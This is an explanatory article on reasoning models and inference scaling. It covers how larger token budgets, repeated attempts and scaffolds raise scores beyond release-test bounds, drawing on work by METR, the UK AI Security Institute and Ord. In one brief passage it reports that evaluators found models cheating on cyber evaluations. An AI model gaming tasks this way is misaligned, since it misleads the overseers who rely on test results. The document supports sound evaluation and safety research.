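# Reasoning models, inference scaling and the limits of capability tests at release

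## How o1 made capability depend on computing time at use

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced the first widely used one, o1, on 12 September 2024. Such a model tends to score higher when it does more computation on each question, and using more computation to improve performance in this way is called inference scaling. This matters for AI safety because developers test models before release partly to find out what they cannot do, and a limit measured with little computation may not hold when the model uses more.

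### What a release test has to show

Many leading developers have promised to let measured capabilities decide which safeguards a model needs, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades a model's risk in several areas. OpenAI graded o1 low for cybersecurity and autonomous action, and medium for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (grades reviewed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*). A developer can justify releasing a model with a low grade by arguing that it tested the model and found it below the level of danger. This argument needs a capability bound at release, meaning a claim, made before or at release, that the model cannot do more than a stated amount.

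A test score does not supply such a bound by itself. An evaluator who sees a model complete a task knows that it can, but a failure establishes only that the model failed with those prompts, those tools and that much computation. After release, users build scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own, and run it on the same problem hundreds of times. A bound that ignores all this applies only to the model as tested and is little help in judging the risk of releasing it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the system card for o1, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on risk and lists fine-tuning, longer runs and other scaffolds among the things that might bring out more than the tests did. Mowshowitz replied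 that a decision to release needs an upper bound.

Evaluators can estimate an upper bound on a model's capability by adding a safety margin to its measured score. Beth Barnes of METR, an independent organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomy, described this method in an October 2024 talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*. Evaluators measure how much elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance, raised the scores of existing models, then lower the alarm threshold by that amount. METR's *autonomy evals guide* gives very approximate estimates of this gain and warns that they could be too high or too low. The practice tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents too well, which would exaggerate the gain, while people with access to a model's weights could probably achieve a larger one. A margin based on older models may also be wrong if the next model responds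 differently to elicitation.

### Where the computation goes

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards good results, and training makes similar outputs more likely. The computation used in these stages is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers a request. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that generating one token takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text already in view. An answer ten times as long therefore takes at least ten times as much computation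 to generate.

A user can use inference compute serially, on one long attempt in which later steps build on earlier ones and the model can detect a mistake and try another approach. The user can also run many separate attempts in parallel, then choose among them by a vote, with a second model that scores the answers, or with a checker such as a suite of software tests.

A release test can miss a dangerous capability that users can reach through parallel attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is one per cent for a dangerous task, an evaluator who runs it ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing only failures. A user who runs it 250 times has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success, and needs only a way to recognise it.

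Researchers knew before o1 that models could solve more problems with more computing time at use. Brown and colleagues let an open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, try each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, up to 250 times. It solved 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt and 56 per cent at least once in 250 attempts, against 43 per cent for the best single-attempt system of the day. Across several tasks and models, the share of problems solved at least once, c, roughly followed c ≈ exp(ak^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to each case (both negative when c rises towards one). The share rose gradually, often over a several-thousandfold increase in attempts, because problems differ so much in difficulty. The gains also depended on having a way to check answers. On a set of mathematics problems without an automatic checker,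 Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 per cent of problems with 100 samples and 98.44 per cent with 10,000. When voting or a scoring model had to choose the answer, the largest improvement over that range was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. For code, where tests can check the answers, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model already solved more bugs than a single attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at under a third of the price.

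### The announcement of 12 September 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) opened with two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question examination for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. One chart plotted accuracy against the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and the other plotted it against inference compute, which OpenAI calls test-time compute. Accuracy climbed steadily in both. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the computation by the same factor. The philosopher Toby Ord later drew conclusions about cost from this feature. The second chart was new for evaluators because it showed a single trained model earning a range of scores, depending on how long it worked.

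OpenAI then combined long chains of reasoning with parallel attempts at each problem. With a single sample per problem, o1 averaged 11.1 of the 15 questions, or 74 per cent. Taking the most common answer among 64 samples raised the average to 12.5, or 83 per cent. Using a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 samples raised it to 13.9, or 93 per cent. The weights stayed the same, while the computation grew to about 64 times and then about 1,000 times that of a single sample. The results do not lie on a single curve, because the method of choosing an answer changed along with the number of samples.

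Voting among many samples was already possible with earlier models, but on the AIME it raised scores more for models that had been trained to reason with reinforcement learning. A vote among 64 samples raised the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. The same vote added about nine points for o1 and about twelve for o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day.

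The gap between scores was wider in a programming contest. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, above the gold medal threshold, without any strategy for choosing which programs to submit. The contest's judging identified the correct programs, as software tests had for Brown and colleagues. The first score was a fair measure of the model under competition rules but understated what it could produce with more attempts.

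o1 reduced the effort users needed to enhance a model's capability. Repeated sampling required somebody to write software that collected the attempts and checked them. A reasoning model does its extra work inside a single request, whether or not the question has an automatic checker. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use o1-preview from the first day, within a weekly query limit that Mowshowitz mentions in *GPT-o1*, his review of the launch. In later reasoning models, any paying user could increase the amount of reasoning by changing a setting, which took no skill. This removed one source of reassurance in the older approach to bounding capability. Barnes accepted in the October talk that evaluators cannot reproduce what a research team might achieve with months of fine-tuning, but took some reassurance from the skilled labour a terrorist group would need to do the same with a stolen model.

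### METR's tests of o1-preview and o1

METR ran into this difficulty in its release test of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which used tasks that measure autonomous work and AI research. It found that the models did not exceed the best public model it had already evaluated, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The models' reasoning and planning looked strong to the people reading the transcripts, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and a high proportion of the remaining failures still looked fixable. According to Mowshowitz, METR had six days of access to the full o1-preview.

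Whether a failure can be fixed affects how METR interprets a low score. Its March 2024 guidance (METR, 2024) separates spurious bottlenecks from real ones. Spurious bottlenecks come from the test set-up, and the evaluator should repair or discount them. Real bottlenecks are those the evaluator tries in good faith to overcome on practice tasks and then leaves alone in the final test. If most failures are spurious, the score is weak evidence of the limit of the model's ability.

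METR's test of o1 itself, published that December, had a similar result. With a scaffold tailored to the model, o1 performed about as well as humans given two hours per task. Mowshowitz read this as a doubling, from about one hour before the tailoring. METR still did not consider the figure a good upper bound. It judged about 70 per cent of the failures it saw to be probably spurious, including wrong use of the tools provided, and OpenAI had not told it which tool formats the model was trained on. METR applies the label "spurious" broadly, and in its experience with earlier models, a little effort fixed about half of such failures. If that held for o1, roughly a third of all its failures would have been easy to fix, still far too many for a confident upper bound.

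A good part of this came from difficulty in operating the model rather than from inference compute. Kwa and colleagues, reporting METR's later measurements, explain that o1-preview and o1 got their own scaffolds because they seemed to struggle with tools, with feedback from the environment and with acting as agents generally. In a sample of 32 failed runs, o1 had given up too early in 16. In their joint test of a pre-release o1, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) had similar trouble with tool-calling and output formatting, which they reduced by adjusting prompts and adding simple ways to recover from errors.

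But better elicitation can also use more inference compute. METR's standard scaffold prompts a model for one command at a time and runs it. The scaffold for o1 prompts the model for a plan, three commands based on the plan and three that are not. The model then rates all six commands twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average rating. A higher score with this scaffold reflects both better elicitation and several times more generated text per step, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

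The clearest evidence on the effect of inference compute alone comes from tests that held the scaffold fixed. US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. On average, single attempts succeeded 35 per cent of the time, while o1 solved 45 per cent of the challenges at least once in ten attempts. US AISI and UK AISI say that they spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and that their results may understate what a user with more time or more attempts could achieve.

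Long single runs helped much less. On METR's AI research tasks, Barnes showed that models levelled off within one continuous run while human experts kept improving. Performance rose substantially when METR split eight hours of computing time into separate half-hour attempts and kept the best result, and it kept rising with more attempts. Barnes was unsure how much weight to give this, because the method needs a task with a clear score and an environment that can be reset after a failure. Asked why larger budgets helped o1 so little, Barnes guessed that the model tried to do most things in one step and made poor use of what it learned along the way. So in the autumn of 2024, the long reasoning that had raised o1's mathematics scores did not yet carry over to long tasks with tools. METR doubted its bound more because elicitation was weak than because anyone had shown that a longer run would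 have changed the result.

A separate problem was that some tests did not use the released model. METR's December results came from an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training finished. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon as saying that the company's own danger tests also used an earlier checkpoint, one that followed instructions less well than the released o1. A developer can correct this kind of error by testing the final model, or at least disclose it. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, published in January 2025, states which tests used a near-final checkpoint and which used the launched model.

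More days of access would have helped METR with the broken tool calls, and access to the final model would have settled the question of the checkpoint. Neither would have removed the limit set by the computing budget, because an evaluator has to stop somewhere and a user can always pay for more. When asked how METR could know that a model had stayed below a threshold for any reason other than weak elicitation, Barnes answered, "Basically we can't." METR later tried to set a bound less directly. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it set out to estimate the most that OpenAI might reach over the following six months, based on experience with earlier systems and the trend in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

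## What happens to test scores when the token budget is raised

The reliability of a trend in time horizon depends on the underlying scores, which depend on when the evaluator stops each run. Evaluators usually set a token budget, which limits how many tokens of text a model may read and write during one attempt at a task. During 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had helped test o1 under an earlier name, raised these budgets far above usual levels and recorded how scores changed. Scores rose considerably on hacking and mathematics tasks but barely changed on a set of medical conversations.

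### Hacking tasks with 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely changed results. Many models lost track of their progress or could not recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly added cost, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. AISI and the security firm Irregular each ran part of their private hacking tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a run to make room for more.

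Success rates kept rising with the token budget, and newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so success grew with the logarithm of the tokens, as o1's accuracy had in OpenAI's charts. AISI warned that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold. AISI also noted that the tasks covered only hacking, that there were too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's.

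AISI has a much longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's average progress was still rising when it reached the token limit. The simulated network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies to weakly defended systems.

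### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

Hacking might have been a special case, so AISI researchers tried larger token budgets in other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist academic questions), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and the hard subset of HealthBench (medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria).

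Every model ran in the same scaffold, with compaction, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's data from The Last Ones and from 71 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles in which the model must retrieve hidden text. Those data came from a partly different set of models, all of which received feedback on whether they had succeeded.

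The table compares average scores at each benchmark's usual published budget and at the raised budget, across the six models and both conditions. Gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which has its own point scale. The last column estimates the gain from a tenfold increase in budget, assuming scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
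|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The error ranges are nearly as wide as the two largest gains. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points is about one and a half problems out of twelve, and newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training. The gain on TerminalBench is small, but the budget there rose by a factor of only 1.4. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, though the error range would grow in proportion. The evidence of no gain is much firmer on HealthBench, where scores stayed flat while the budget rose more than 600-fold.

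McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising at the largest budgets. They counted a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of tokens, it rose at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens and for all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

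Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks in this analysis. A test that keeps its old budget may therefore miss a growing share of what each new model can do. However, AISI reported in July that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

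### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, relates the tokens a task requires to the time a skilled human would take. AISI found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. That minimum rose with human time roughly as a power law, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long would need five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget that comfortably covers a ten-minute task can therefore run out partway through a ten-hour one, even if the model is making progress. For example, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

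The relationship between task length and the tokens needed is loose. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, which rise faster than its own exponent implies. Some models need far fewer tokens than these figures suggest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six hacking tasks rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time within that limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

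Running out of tokens on long tasks lowers a model's estimated time horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimate the horizon by fitting p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts its input to a probability, which is one half when t equals h. AISI uses a similar fit but defines the horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Failures caused by running out of tokens make the fitted curve drop too early, so the estimated horizon is too short.

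In the July results, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of frontier models on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The trend across models released over the past year also became about 60 per cent steeper, which shortens the doubling time by a little over a third. This affects METR's method of setting a bound, described above. Projecting a horizon six months ahead requires both a starting value and a growth rate, and a low budget can lead an evaluator to underestimate both.

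The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI said in May that it kept the 2.5-million-token limit so that results would stay comparable over time, and that without the limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. The longest task in its suite then took 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the suite. METR has a similar difficulty, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its own measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI's result is good evidence that the cap had lowered the horizon substantially, but weaker evidence that it had lowered it by a factor of seven.

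Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates long tasks that take more tokens, as they take a person more hours, from tasks on which a model uses many tokens to make up for a lack of skill. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, expects tokens to rise roughly in proportion to task length in the first case. In the second, it expects poorer returns, with perhaps eight times the compute needed to double the horizon. AISI's figures fall between these, at about three times the tokens for each doubling. A release test with a low token budget gives too low a score in either case, but the distinction affects how much the added capability costs, which the next section covers.

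The July post also reports a gain of about 25 per cent on software tasks, while McFadyen and colleagues found gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two benchmarks. These results are compatible because they start from different budgets. The post measures the rise from 1 million to 10 million tokens, while the paper starts at 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, when models had already made most of the progress. McFadyen and colleagues started at the top of the usual range, which is wide. TerminalBench's time limits run from ten minutes to 3.3 hours per task, which they convert to between about 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens. An evaluator who set a budget near the lower end would miss far more than 1.3 points.

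### What a rising curve and a plateau establish

AISI recommends that evaluators report a capability curve, which plots performance against inference compute, instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is a lower bound on capability, and the slope suggests that the model would have scored higher with a larger budget. The last score therefore cannot support a claim that the model is unable to pass a danger threshold just above it.

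A plateau, where more inference compute adds almost nothing, seems to support such a claim better, and evaluators have used it that way. Kwa and colleagues gave models token limits high enough for success to level off. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then. It found only modest gains beyond 5 million and concluded that the models it had compared were unlikely to benefit from more tokens. METR still checks after each set of runs whether the model had enough. But *metrics of model ability* (2026), a METR research note, points out that a score at the plateau is undefined if the curve never flattens, which is what AISI found on its capture-the-flag challenges.

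AISI's findings show that a plateau applies only to the protocol that produced it, meaning the scaffold, the feedback and the rules for spending tokens. They do not show that METR was wrong about those models, since METR tested mostly software work with a different scaffold. On METR's own AI research tasks, RE-Bench, for example, the levelling off that Barnes described appears only within a single attempt. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher...*, a post by METR staff, joelbkr points out that a scaffold could run separate attempts one after another and keep the best result, which would remove the plateau without changing the model.

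McFadyen and colleagues found something similar when they divided a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts. The share of Humanity's Last Exam questions that models solved at least once rose from 42 to 61 per cent. On HealthBench, where a score above the median counted as a success, it rose from 50 to 78 per cent, although the benchmark had looked insensitive to extra tokens within one attempt. Some of the HealthBench gain may come from luck in the marking, because the language model that graded the answers made large errors in both directions. The researchers argue that these errors cancel on average, but they do not cancel when only the best of ten attempts counts. On Humanity's Last Exam they found one wrong answer marked correct among 2,186, so the gain there is much more secure.

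Scores also depend on the rule for ending an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a model once it had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended 98 per cent of attempts at Humanity's Last Exam, and only 2 per cent used the full 5 million tokens. That curve flattens at the end mostly because the models had stopped producing new answers, and a different prompt or a fresh start might have changed that.

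Newer models rely less on starting over. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones, unlike the models Barnes described in 2024. The benefit of longer attempts still seems to have a limit. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on four open-ended benchmarks. After the first few compactions, the agents improved no faster than a model that makes independent attempts and keeps the best, a method whose gains grow only with the logarithm of compute.

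Scores can also plateau for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview both levelled off within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack. AISI reported in May that this checkpoint finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so its plateau is weak evidence of how it would do on a harder network.

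### Where extra tokens help, and who can use them

The high-budget scores assume a way to identify the correct submission, which a real user may lack. McFadyen and colleagues credit an attempt if any submission was correct, even when the model had no way to identify it. When they counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. Brown and colleagues had already encountered the same difficulty in identifying correct answers in mathematics.

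On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points (± 12.3) when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 8.3 (± 7.5) when they did not. On FrontierMath the two gains were almost equal, at 11.9 and 11.4 points. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't provide this feedback, but an attacker often gets it automatically, because an exploit either opens the system or fails. AISI's assumption that feedback is available is therefore more realistic for hacking than for academic questions.

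A solved task counts towards a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model solved it without cheating. On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some of the successes may therefore overstate hacking skill, so evaluators need to read the transcripts of successes as well as failures.

AISI's way of drawing the curves also hides any harm from longer work, because later mistakes cannot reduce a score that an attempt has already earned. Longer reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits there are if you have an apple and an orange, surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractions,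 DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent between its shortest and longest answers. Gema and colleagues built these tasks to provoke the problem, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests did not decline. The lower-bound argument still holds, because a user can choose a shorter budget where that works better, but an evaluator who tests only the largest budget may miss a model's best performance.

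Extra tokens help most when the model can check its work as it goes, by running a program or trying an exploit, and then correct what failed. They help less when the model lacks the knowledge it needs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning could even lower performance on tasks that depend heavily on facts. More tokens also don't always lead a model to a better plan. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents tried to improve other language models by training them. On the hardest benchmark, problems from the AIME mathematics examination, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, a difference within the noise. The agents had used the tokens to refine their initial strategy when the task needed a different one.

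Even so, a flat result in one of these weaker fields is poor evidence of a fixed limit. McFadyen and colleagues say that HealthBench scores may have stayed flat because the models lacked medical knowledge, because the automatic marker could not detect better answers, or because the scaffold did not suit the task. Only missing knowledge would be a limit of the model itself, and a user could supply some of it with a search tool, which the HealthBench test did not include.

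## What extra capability costs, and whether a limit can be stated for a budget

If a model's score keeps rising with its token budget, the practical limit on its capability may be how much a user can spend. An evaluator who cannot rule out that a model will complete a dangerous task might still be able to say that completing it would cost more than an attacker could pay. That claim depends on how steeply cost rises with capability and how long current prices last.

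### Equal gains for multiplied cost

Ord took up the first of these in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. It starts from OpenAI's charts of o1's accuracy, which show straight lines when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain in score therefore multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. If ten times the compute adds ten points, the next ten points take a hundred times the original amount. Brute force typically scales this way, and the curves that Brown and colleagues drew for repeated sampling also looked straight between about 20 and 80 per cent. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis, so nobody outside the company could tell by how much.

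A new model can improve on such a curve in several ways, which affect a cost limit differently. It can make every result cheaper by a constant factor, which Ord considers the least impressive improvement. It can raise the plateau, making it possible to reach scores that no amount of spending could achieve before. It can also steepen the slope, which makes the most expensive results much cheaper. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip hopeless lines of play and halves the exponent in the compute required. A result that once took a million times the baseline compute would then take a thousand times.

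ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, scored 75.7 per cent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024, which took about 172 times the compute. That is a gain of roughly 1.6 points for each doubling of compute. Ord put the cost of the larger run at about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person.

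ARC Prize has since changed its cost estimate twice. In March 2025 it applied the rates of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. Ord (2025) pointed out in a thread that this raised the cheaper run from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and presumed that the larger one now cost $30,000. Sherwood News gave the same $30,000 figure. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the lower rates of o3-pro, and its estimates are now $26 and $4,560. The larger run's token count, about 57 million per puzzle, stayed the same. A limit stated in dollars can therefore change tenfold without any change to the model. A limit stated in tokens avoids this problem, although a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model.

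### A worked example

AISI's illustration of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million can serve to estimate a cost. The budget grows 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the line stays straight, the success rate at a budget of T million tokens is

5 + 25 × log(T/2) / log(25) per cent.

Reaching 50 per cent takes another 3.7 doublings, to about 650 million tokens. AISI reports an average cost of around $10 per run under its 50-million-token cap, which scales to around $130 at 13 times the budget. But that average includes runs that ended early. The most expensive run cost just under $60, so an attempt that used its whole budget might cost up to about $790.

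This calculation assumes that the model does not plateau and that the price per token stays constant. It is also very sensitive to error in the measured scores. If the true success rate at 50 million tokens were 35 per cent, the model would need 250 million tokens to reach 50 per cent. If it were 25 per cent, the model would need 2.8 billion, about 11 times as many.

The calculation also assumes one long attempt, but shorter repeated attempts may be cheaper. If the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, two attempts at 50 million tokens give a 51 per cent chance of at least one success, for about $20. If the model always solves the same 30 per cent of tasks and never the rest, retrying gains nothing. Real tasks fall between these two cases.

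Irregular, AISI's partner in these tests, proposes accounting for retries by measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that this figure first fell as they raised the budget, because more attempts succeeded, and later rose, because the extra tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong. An attacker who can retry would stop each attempt near the budget where cost per success is lowest, so a cost limit should be based on that minimum. For tasks like those in the example, an ordinary criminal could afford even the higher estimates, so cost does not provide a useful limit.

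### How falling prices move the limit

Ord expected o3's costs to fall, but slowly. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, while the price of compute fell by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Together these would cut costs about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold fall would take about five years. Ord warned that the estimates were uncertain and might not carry over from training to inference.

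The price fell much faster on this benchmark. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a newsletter article on the release of GPT-5.2, reports that o3 scored 88 per cent at roughly $4,500 per puzzle and that GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 90 per cent a year later for roughly $12, nearly 400 times less. That is still more than the $5 or so that ARC Prize paid people, and developers had had a year to work on a well-known test. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50-fold.

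The table applies these rates to two results. The middle column shows what a result that costs $10,000 today would cost after one year. The last column shows how long it would take before someone with $10,000 could afford a result that costs $1 million today.

| Yearly fall in price | $10,000 result after a year | Time for $1 million to fall to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (cheaper compute only) | $7,100 | 13.7 years |
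| 4-fold (Ord's expectation) | $2,500 | 3.3 years |
| 9-fold (Epoch AI's slowest) | $1,100 | 2.1 years |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI's median) | $200 | 14 months |
| 900-fold (Epoch AI's fastest) | $11 | 8 months |

The faster rates describe the cheapest way to reach a score with any model on the market, so they include the effect of new models. A developer who states a cost limit for one released model faces a slower decline in cost, which comes from cheaper chips, more efficient software for running the model and the developer's own price cuts. Better scaffolds could lower the cost further. The limit may hold for that model while a newer one produces the same result for a fraction of the money, which should be caught in the newer model's own release test.

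### Who can afford the expensive answers

High running costs would also change who can do harm with a model and on what scale. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a future in which developers improve models mainly by using more compute on each request. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times the inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study the systems before they spread.

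Stolen weights become less valuable in this future, because a thief saves the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer. Openly released weights matter somewhat less for the same reason. But Ord adds an exception that matters a great deal for release tests, which is that someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few good answers and can spend heavily on each. Inference scaling increases the number of models that could help that person. Ord suggests that such a user might use 100,000 times as much compute on a few tasks, although current methods often stop improving before that point.

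Cost therefore does more to limit harms that require many copies of a model working at once, such as mass fraud, than harms that follow from a single success. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish the high-budget end of a capability curve, which indicates what well-funded groups could achieve, from the low-budget end, which indicates what people with little money could achieve.

A developer that runs its own model can also cap what each customer spends, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A spending cap on a closed model may therefore be effective for only a few months, until people can run a similar model on their own hardware.

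### Ord and Greenblatt on where recent gains came from

The protection that cost offers also depends on whether new capabilities are becoming more expensive to use. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) argues that they are. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, assuming that Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one. A line through the newer model's scores at different lengths of reasoning shows how it would have scored with as few tokens as the older one. Ord attributed the newer model's gain at that length to reinforcement learning, and the rest of its gain to inference scaling.

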